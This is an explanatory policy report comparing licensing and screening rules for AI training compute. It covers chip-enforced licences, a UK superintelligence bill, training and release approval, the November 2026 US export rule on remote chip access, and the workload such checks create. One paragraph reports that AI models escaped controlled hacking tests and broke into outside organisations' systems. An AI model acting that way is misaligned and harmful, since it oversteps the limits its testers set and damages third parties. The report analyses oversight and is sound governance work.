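None of these proposals is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not exist. They still matter for comparing the two rules because all four ban training runs above a ceiling. Under the two with the lowest ceilings, a frontier developer could not get a licence for a new model like those of 2025. An argument for default-deny can therefore support either examining large runs or banning them all. The only reason to prefer examination is a belief that an authority can tell good applications from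 bad ones.

### Licences that the chip enforces

Companies that own their data centres would be checking themselves, so some researchers want the chip to enforce the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, called offline licensing.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent device number. It also stores the licence issuer's public key, which lets the chip verify the issuer's digital signature without being able to forge it.
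2. The issuer sends the operator a small file that contains the chip's device number, a serial number and a compute budget, meaning the amount of work the chip may do. The issuer signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature and the device number, so an operator cannot write its own licence or move one to another chip. It also rejects old serial numbers, which prevents reuse.
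4. A meter on the chip counts the work done. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations, are one candidate because they are fairly easy to count and hard to falsify.
5. When the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator loads a new signed licence.

Chips that need regular licence renewals to keep running would build Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults into the hardware. If a renewal fails to arrive, an honest operator's chips stop and the operator complains. The authority could also stop a run partway through by declining to renew its licence, without the provider's help.

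How quickly the authority could stop a run by withholding renewal depends on how much computing each licence allows. If each licence lasted a week at full use, 10,000 chips running for 90 days would need 130,000 licences. Licensing each chip once for the whole run would take only 10,000, but the authority could no longer stop the run by withholding renewal. O'Gara and colleagues list both the right budget size and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as open questions.

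Chips are also limited in what they can enforce. Each chip counts only its own work, so somebody would have to add up the licences to see that 10,000 chips belong to one run. A count of clock cycles does not show whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. Tampering would make failures silent again, because an operator who disables the meter has no reason to report it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker.

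Nobody has deployed chip-based licensing for AI training. The closest commercial example is Intel On Demand, which sells licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. Secure Boot, a related feature common on personal computers, prevents a machine from starting if the signature on its basic software is wrong. O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing AI chips "nascent" in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include offline licensing in their Pause Button, concede that not all of their hardware measures are ready, and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as unfinished. For now, default-deny would depend on providers, inspectors and the law.

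### The UK bill on superintelligence

A bill now before the UK Parliament combines an outright ban with something much closer to screening. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, and the legal news service Out-Law reports that these very rarely become law. The government will not back it but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

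ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop a superintelligent system deliberately or recklessly. It defines such a system as one that could seriously damage the country's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court could not easily apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the draft also covers three kinds of "precursor", each under a different rule.

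The draft act treats compute as a precursor resource. The Home Secretary would designate important providers, who would have to keep a register of their customers, the amount of computing each one gets and, where known, its purpose. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report if it knew or suspected that somebody was using its computing for an offence under the act. Customers would not need permission to train, and the draft contains no threshold in FLOP. This is a default-allow system with record-keeping and reporting, broadly similar to Egan and Heim's scheme but without their blacklist.

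Precursor skills are abilities an AI system can exercise largely without human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against materially improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour during training. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse would be an offence.

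The strictest rule applies to precursor *accelerants*, research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and would ban it with penalties of up to life imprisonment. The ban would apply when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. In effect, a developer would need permission at each of these stages, but one of its own employees could give it.

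The draft would also let the government halt training that breaks no rule, which screening cannot do. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a precursor skill was approaching a level that endangered national security. Each direction could last up to six months and be renewed after a review. But the run would continue until officials found evidence and acted on it. So although the bill's supporters want to prohibit superintelligence altogether, providers would still allow training runs by default.

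### A licence to train and approval to release

A government can also require approval after training, before a developer releases a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed it, in a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

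Training licences and release approval are both default-deny rules, but one blocks training and the other blocks release. Examiners have to judge a training licence application on a plan and a forecast, because there is no model to test yet, but the compute provider can enforce the licence by withholding chips. Examiners deciding on release can test the model itself, so their judgement is much better informed. By then, however, the developer already has the weights and can use the model internally, lose it to theft or make mistakes while testing it.

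AI models have already caused accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped controlled tests of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations, apparently because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Mondaq, 2026). Developers must run such tests before they can show a regulator that a model is fit for release, so a check on release comes too late to prevent these accidents.

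A training licence would not have prevented them automatically either. The authority would have had to make secure testing a condition of the licence and check that the developer complied, which it could do beforehand only if it could foresee that the run would produce a model with such skills. The two checks complement each other fairly well, since the licence covers containment during development and the release approval covers what the model can do. A government that could run only one would have to decide whether it worried more about accidents inside laboratories or about what users do with finished models.

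### Is the size of a run a good measure of danger?

The main technical objection to licensing large runs is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A large run may produce a harmless model, and a smaller run may produce a dangerous one if the developer has better algorithms or adds new skills to an existing model through post-training. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is only an indirect proxy.

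Supporters reply that the threshold only selects which runs the authority will examine, so a rough measure of danger is enough. A harmless large run passes the examination and receives its licence. Compute is also a practical trigger because it is a number that people can check and, unlike a model's abilities, it is known before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measures such as how fast chips exchange data, and thought them useful for follow-up checks but too complex and variable for a clear trigger.

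The reply works for a licence but not for a ban. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits all runs above 10^24 FLOP without reviewing them, so even a harmless run stays prohibited. They have to defend that ceiling instead by arguing that nobody can reliably identify the harmless runs and that one mistake could be irreversible.

A licence requirement for large runs would miss small dangerous runs, which no one would examine. Catching them would require a lower threshold, which would have to keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a panel of experts revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If developers needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score one year and a quarter of that the next, the panel could also cut the threshold to a quarter, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

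Egan and Heim would keep raising the threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that it must fall as algorithms improve, so that it continues to cover the same abilities. The threshold can rise if only the newest models are dangerous, because defenders have had time to prepare for older ones. If a model that can help to make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of who else has one, the threshold has to fall, and the authority will have to examine more and more developers who are far from the frontier.

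## Designs that combine a list, a threshold and a licence

An authority that faces more and more applications can examine some more closely than others. Sanctions and export law have long allowed most trade by default and denied it by default for particular countries, goods or buyers. In November 2026 the United States extended this approach to rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence for some of the hardware that foreign data centres use to serve large customers from China and other embargoed countries.

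### How sanctions and export law mix the two defaults

An embargo applies default-deny to a whole country. Under the US embargo on Cuba, Americans may not do business with the country unless a licence permits it. OFAC publishes *general licences* for whole classes of activity, which have included family visits and journalism. Anyone who meets the conditions of a general licence can use it without applying. A company whose plans fall outside every general licence has to apply for its own and wait for a decision.

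Law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl examine the same distinction across US regulation in *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014). With an individual permit, which they call a specific permit, an agency studies one applicant's plans before deciding. With a general permit, it decides once for a whole class of activity, sets conditions, and lets anyone who meets them proceed. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, issues general permits for minor construction work in wetlands but examines large projects one by one. Biber and Ruhl treat the two as ends of a range, because an agency can also ask users of a general permit to notify it or file reports. General permits suit activities that are common, similar and unlikely to do much harm, while individual permits suit cases where plans differ and a single bad decision could do serious harm.

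A compute threshold works much like a general licence for every run below it, except that a general licence can carry conditions. A government could therefore allow medium-sized runs as long as the developer reports them, and examine only the largest.

Export law also uses lists both to impose licence requirements, as the Entity List does for goods that others can buy freely, and to exempt approved recipients from licences that others need. For example, most shipments of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but none is necessary if the US government has approved the recipient and every end user in advance, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials can use both kinds of list at once. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*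 (2024) alongside new entries on the Entity List and removals from its programme of "validated end-users", buyers it has approved in advance.

An approved list is default-deny for everyone not on it, which can unexpectedly affect companies in friendly countries. The November 2026 rule also requires manufacturers to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so their business faces immediate disruption unless the bureau has already approved them.

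Licence requirements also differ in whether officials review applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case with neither. A presumption of approval can make a licence requirement little more than a filing duty, while a presumption of denial makes it close to a ban. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the bureau combined several of these tools in October 2023. The bureau extended licence requirements for advanced chips to 43 countries, but also introduced a presumption of approval for some products that faced foreign competition and two temporary general licences for work on behalf of companies from less sensitive places.

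Officials can also make a licence easier to get without removing the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, did this for direct sales of some lower-performance chips to China, which can now be reviewed case by case instead of facing the usual presumption of denial. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Production for China must not take factory capacity from US customers, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The last condition concerns who ends up using the chips, but the first two protect US supply, so a licence requirement imposed for security reasons can come to serve other purposes.

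### Why it can make sense to examine only some customers

The main argument for mixing the rules is that close examination is worth its cost only where risk is concentrated. Suppose officials can identify a group of customers in which one run in five is dangerous, while among all other customers it is one in a thousand. Under the earlier formula, with the same example figures for the cost of delay and for the dangerous runs that only a licence check would stop, licensing the first group is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than $80 million in damage. For everyone else, the damage would have to exceed about $20 billion. A government that expected damage of $1 billion would therefore require licences only for the first group.

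A list of suspect countries or companies is meant to identify customers whose runs are more likely to be dangerous, while a threshold is meant to identify the runs that could do the most damage, assuming that danger grows with size. Requiring both limits review to large requests from suspect customers, a much smaller group than either test would select alone.

But the argument depends on officials being able to tell in advance where the risk lies. If they misjudge it, they examine the wrong people closely and leave the rest alone. A dangerous customer can also try to pass as a member of the trusted group. A mixed rule therefore needs to settle how to treat customers whom officials cannot place in either group, and the November 2026 rule does so in an unusual way.

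### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in response to Chinese companies that rented advanced US chips abroad because they could not lawfully buy them. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and its main provision adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. Whoever exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country must get the licence, so chip sellers and data-centre operators apply for it, not the customers who rent the chips.

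To find out whether it needs a licence, a supplier has to work through the following questions.

1. *Are the goods covered?* The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory chips.
2. *Where are they going?* The rule applies to data centres in every foreign country, including allied ones. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.
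3. *Whom does the data centre serve?* The rule concerns companies with their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a list of more than 20 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers companies anywhere else whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.
4. *Whom do its customers serve?* A customer from an unrestricted country can also trigger the requirement if it trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company.
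5. *How much computing do these companies get?* The threshold is 12 million *aggregate TPP*, the total processing performance of all the chips concerned.
6. *What does the supplier know?* It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre exceeds, or will exceed, the threshold for these companies. As in the 2024 proposal, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

If the answers lead to a licence requirement, the supplier applies to the bureau, which decides case by case. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the usual exceptions in export law do not apply unless the bureau provides otherwise. The one special exemption is for computing used only by commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and the supplier must still report the arrangement. An online shop from Shanghai that used the same chips for a chatbot would not qualify,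 because a chatbot generates new text.

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. By the National Law Review's calculations, it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s.

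The threshold measures computing capacity, which can be converted into training compute over a given period. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about five months to perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-R1 required. A restricted company willing to wait that long could therefore rent slightly less than the threshold and train a model of that size without triggering section 744.24. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips like those in the earlier examples would need about 13 times the threshold.

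Splitting a cluster between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold. The supplier has to count the computing that restricted companies receive across *linked data centres*, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the text does not make clear whether operators must add up the computing that separate restricted customers receive. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their computing were added together.

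The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European banks and later rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. The same applies if the operator got the chips second-hand and had no part in the original import. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this in writing.

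Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying by then is not enough. A centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", so it could lose access to the chips it needs for its other customers.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use, because the government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. As a penalty, the bureau may put foreign companies that evade the rule on its blacklist, the Entity List.

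### When the data centre cannot answer

A supplier is supposed to collect information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. The bureau wants this information to stop restricted companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off subsidiaries. If the data centre refuses to provide the information or does not have it, the rule treats this as a "red flag" and presumes the supplier knows that the data centre is above the threshold. Unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale, it needs a licence.

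A blacklist lets an unknown customer through, but under the November rule a lack of information about the data centre's customers can stop a shipment of chips. In effect, an otherwise default-allow system has become default-deny for buyers whose customers nobody can identify.

The change has the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for refusing by default, which is that mistaken refusals are noticed quickly. A data centre with honest customers and poor records will soon learn that its chips will not be delivered, and it can fix the problem by asking its customers who owns them. Without the presumption, a supplier would have a reason not to ask about ownership, since it could then truthfully say it did not know.

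However, the presumption concerns data centres that cannot or will not answer, so it does little against one that gives complete but false answers. It also works mainly at the moment of sale. An operator that already has all the chips it wants is still liable for what it knows, but it no longer has to answer a supplier's questions. A supplier can also overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt or applying for a licence, which makes the presumption weaker than a plain refusal.

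### Three invented customers

Suppose that a data centre in Norway has 20,000 H100s and wants to buy more. None of its customers is on the Entity List.

The first customer is a robotics company from Shenzhen that wants 400 of the chips, which total about 6.3 million TPP, roughly half the threshold. If the company is the data centre's only restricted customer, the supplier of the new chips needs no licence. If the company also rents 400 chips at a linked site in Finland, the total is about 12.7 million and the supplier does need one. Even 400 chips could require a licence in a very small data centre, because the bureau maintains that a provision from October 2023 already requires one when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing.

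In the second case, the same company wants to use 10,000 chips to train a large language model. This is far above the threshold, so the supplier needs a licence if the chips are new, and the data centre needs one if it already has them. Officials review the application case by case. This is a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial the company would face if it tried to buy the chips, but the rule does not specify what officials will consider.

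The third customer is a company registered in Dublin that belongs to a trust and wants 10,000 chips. The data centre has asked who benefits from the trust but has had no answer. It cannot show the supplier that the company is unrestricted, so the supplier is presumed to know that the data centre will exceed the threshold. The supplier must find out who the owner is, apply for a licence or cancel the sale. If the owner is a family in Cork and the company doesn't work for restricted companies, no licence is necessary. If the owner is a company in Macau, the third customer is in the same position as the second. Under a plain blacklist, the Dublin company would have got its chips unless somebody had found a match on the list.

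A Paris developer with known French owners and no restricted clients would need no licence for the same order. Nobody would ask what it planned to train, which abilities the model might have or how it would keep the model from escaping during tests. The bureau says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule regulates who gets computing, and an applicant's safety plans don't affect whether it needs a licence. The threshold also doesn't distinguish training from running a finished model, so a restricted company that only wants to run a chatbot for its staff can need a licence too.

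Although the rule uses licences, it is closer to the screening proposals than to the licensing proposals. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, its restrictions depend on who the customer is, but above its threshold it restricts many more Chinese companies than are on the Entity List. It doesn't cover the case that most worries supporters of training licences, a respectable developer that makes a dangerous model. The rule doesn't apply to computing inside the United States, so it is weaker there than the screening proposals.

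### The AI Diffusion Rule and the draft of March 2026

The November rule also repealed a much broader attempt at default-deny, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule, published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the bureau would have judged applications by the destination's sensitivity, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted.

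Exceptions and country tiers would have softened the licence requirement. Close allies faced few limits, most other countries had caps on the computing they could receive, and embargoed countries faced the strictest treatment. Any customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as about 1,700 advanced chips. A data-centre company could also apply to become a "universal validated end user", which would let it build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. The bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* explains that such a company still had to keep within limits on how its computing was spread between regions.

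Most of the Diffusion Rule's duties were to start on 15 May 2025 and the rest in January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Because the Diffusion Rule was never enforced, there is no evidence of how many licence applications it would have produced or whether its exceptions would have kept ordinary trade moving.

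The two rules compare as follows.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where a licence is needed for advanced AI chips | Every country, with exceptions | About 45 countries; elsewhere only for restricted buyers or for data centres that serve them above the threshold |
| Amount allowed without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | Up to 12 million aggregate TPP of access for restricted companies; no limit for other customers |
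| Approved recipients | Universal and national approvals for data-centre companies | General validated end-user programme; approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates |
| Model weights | Licence for the weights of some advanced models that developers keep private | No control |
| Status | Never enforced; repealed | In force since 19 November 2026 |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low and predicts that more companies will reach it than would have exceeded the old allowance. That comparison is only partly fair, because the Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to a customer, whoever used them afterwards, while the new rule counts the computing that restricted companies receive. A data centre in Poland that serves only Polish companies can now buy unlimited chips without a licence. For a data centre with large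 Chinese customers, the new rule is stricter.

Another draft, reported in March 2026, would have required licences worldwide, but the November rule does not. The government moved from a system in which every foreign buyer needed permission or an exception to one in which most need neither. Buyers in the five new countries need one or the other, and the Secretary can add more countries, so the licence requirement could spread again without a new worldwide rule.

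### Lawyers' objections to the rule

The most serious legal objection is that the bureau may not have the power to do all of this. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing through a grid or cloud is not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that rents out computing time ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access. The bill had some bipartisan support but did not become law, which makes it harder for the bureau to argue that it already had the power.

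As drafted, the rule could be defended as a control on chips, which export law has always covered. Section 744.24 requires a licence to ship or transfer them, and the bureau treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as another transfer. If courts accept that reading, the main part of the rule can survive even if the bureau has no power over computing services as such. The 90-day requirement for existing customers is more vulnerable to challenge, because it makes data centres get a licence to continue a service. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

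Lawyers also object to the bureau's claim that the October 2023 provision already covered data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company. The bureau encourages companies that broke the provision to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks this as a prohibition that had supposedly existed for years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about earlier deployments significant but contestable. The risk for a data centre is considerable, since a contract that its lawyers approved in 2024 could now count as a past violation.

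The rule does not expressly define the "significant volume" of computing that triggers the 90-day deadline, although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million threshold. Katten found that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. It exempts them, but its introduction allows operators serving them to continue for only 90 days without a licence. It is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer by 17 February.

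The bureau issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual prior notice and public comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do this. People can comment until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime. The objections about unclear wording therefore matter in practice, because companies have to act on the text before the bureau has had a chance to clarify it.

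The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the official case for the rule in a short press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The bureau argues that cloud computing lets people use advanced US chips remotely, and that the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipping the chips. The release does not answer the legal objections or mention the opinions of 2009 and 2014. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

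## How many checks each rule needs

Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier may have to answer six questions about a single shipment. The total work a rule creates depends on the number of checks and how long each one takes. Screening checks every customer quickly and often, while licensing puts a few large training runs through a slow review. Licensing needs far fewer checks by a simple count, but that count leaves out much of the work licensing requires.

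### What screening has to check

US sanctions lists contained more than 17,000 entries in July 2026, according to *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenSanctions, a company that republishes such lists, lists 38,569 entities for OFAC's main list alone in its *Consolidated Sanctions*, presumably because it counts linked records separately.

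Officials add names faster than they used to. New sanctions listings rose from 880 in 2017 to over 3,000 in 2024, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*. They fell to 1,764 in 2025, when the Commerce Department also added 183 names to the Entity List, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

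OFAC also removes names and corrects entries. In July 2026 it added 178 people and organisations to its main list, identified 28 ships as blocked property and removed 133 names. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, records such changes on 11 days. OpenSanctions rereads the official list every two hours.

Suppose a bank has 10 million customers and handles 5 million payments a day (both figures are invented). If it screened every customer again on each of those 11 days, it would make 110 million customer checks in the month, plus 150 million payment checks. It could cut the number of name comparisons for existing customers by a factor of about 900 by comparing them only with the new entries. It would still have to compare each payment with the whole list, because the bank may not know the other party.

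A compute provider would have less to screen because it doesn't carry payments between other people. Software can do nearly all the checking of its customers and their owners, and the provider needs people only to handle alerts.

An ownership rule can multiply the checks a blacklist requires without adding names to the list. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued an "Affiliates Rule", which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed party. CNAS cites an estimate that this could raise the number of restricted Chinese parties from about 1,300 to over 20,000. Companies would have to identify the unlisted parties themselves. The department suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade deal with China.

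A reviewer can quickly dismiss a mistaken match if the entry includes a birth date or passport number, but many old entries lack these details. OFAC therefore improved the details of 22 entries in July 2026 and merged 18 sets of duplicates, according to US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

### How many runs would need a licence

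Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, has identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. It estimates that two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, took more than 10^26 FLOP, though it calls the Claude estimate speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. In a separate summary, Epoch lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest training run it knows of.

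Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They first projected that the total computing power used by AI companies would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided this amount among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year are as follows.

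| Trained with more than | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how concentrated the industry will be. If the largest run took half of a year's training compute, at most two developers could train at that size, compared with up to 20 if it took a twentieth. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, the true counts fell within its ranges. That is encouraging, but they had also used data from those years to build the method.

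Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts faster growth, with about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. For 2030, it predicts 61 models in its slow scenario and 528 in its fast one.

A licensing authority's workload would depend more on the number of new runs each year than on the total. Subtracting each year's median forecast from the next year's gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, or 34 above 10^26. At the 10^26 threshold, an authority would have to decide a case about every 11 days. The forecasts cover the whole world, so one country's authority would have fewer cases. But the forecasts leave out unreleased models, which would also need licences.

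### What happens when the threshold falls

A lower threshold covers many more models. By Kumar and Manning's count, there were 4 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Their data include only "notable" models, such as highly cited, expensive or widely used ones, so they miss many small models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, fewer than half of which were notable.

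Comparing those 324 with the 33 above 10^25 FLOP suggests that the count roughly triples each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten. If so, there were about 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and about 1,000 above 10^22. The 10^22 figure is a guess. Kumar and Manning warn that counts near that threshold are unreliable, because few models of that size attract enough attention to enter the database.

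There could also be many more runs than published models. The 16-chip cluster in the proposal by Scher and colleagues could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed, so its owner could need permission 50 times a year. A laboratory might publish one model from those 50 runs.

If the threshold were lowered from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, an authority could also no longer ignore small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100. Most of these presumably hold ordinary servers, but 100 AI chips running at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four months, compared with more than three years for 10^25.

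### Metering everyone to find a few

To find the few runs that need a licence, a provider has to monitor many customers who will never need one. At the earlier round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, about 320 chips running at full speed for a year would perform 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider would have to meter every customer with more than about 320 chips, even if most of them only ran finished models. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to meter every customer with more than about 32 chips. At 10^22 FLOP, a single chip could cross the threshold in four months, so the provider would have to meter everyone who rents one.

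Metering chip-hours is easy because providers already do it for billing, but determining what the chips were doing is harder. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, 60% of AI computing in 2026 goes to something other than training released models, mainly answering users and running experiments. Estimates vary widely, and Kumar and Manning mention another model in which training accounts for 90% of AI computing in 2024. Either way, a provider that counted all chip-hours as training would demand licences from companies that only run a chatbot.

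Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic that providers could tell training from other uses. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and sends a lot of data between them. When chips serve users, demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, and the chips can work in smaller groups. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart. The model produces many answers, and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score. To a provider, producing those answers can look much like serving users.

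The November 2026 rule avoids the problem by counting capacity, whatever the customer does with it. A training licence could do the same, but it would then also require permission for large-scale uses other than training.

### What counts as one run

Even a provider that metered chip-hours perfectly would need to know which ones went into the same model. Developers rarely train a model in one uninterrupted run, and several common practices make the total compute used unclear.

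Before a large training run, developers test many smaller versions to find the best method. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. If a licensing rule counts only the final run, a developer can use a lot of computing power on experiments without a licence. If it also counts the experiments, the developer may need a licence before it knows what it wants to train.

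When chips fail during a run, the developer resumes from a saved copy of the model. The provider's meter counts the lost work, though it contributed nothing to the finished model. A developer may also abandon a run after a month and start again with a different design, and the authority then has to decide whether the second attempt needs a new licence.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, could increase the number of cases most. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. It also leaves out the many variants that others have made of Meta's Llama models. An authority that counted each variant would receive far more applications than there are models in Epoch's totals. The rule proposed by Miotti and colleagues would count even the smallest fine-tuning run if it made the model more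 capable.

Finally, a developer may use several providers. If it performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP with each of two companies, neither sees a run above 10^25. Somebody would have to collect reports from both, know that the two jobs produced one model, and add them up. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication between chips to make it easier to spread the work over several places. Developers may split a run between providers because of price or a shortage of chips, as well as to avoid the rule.

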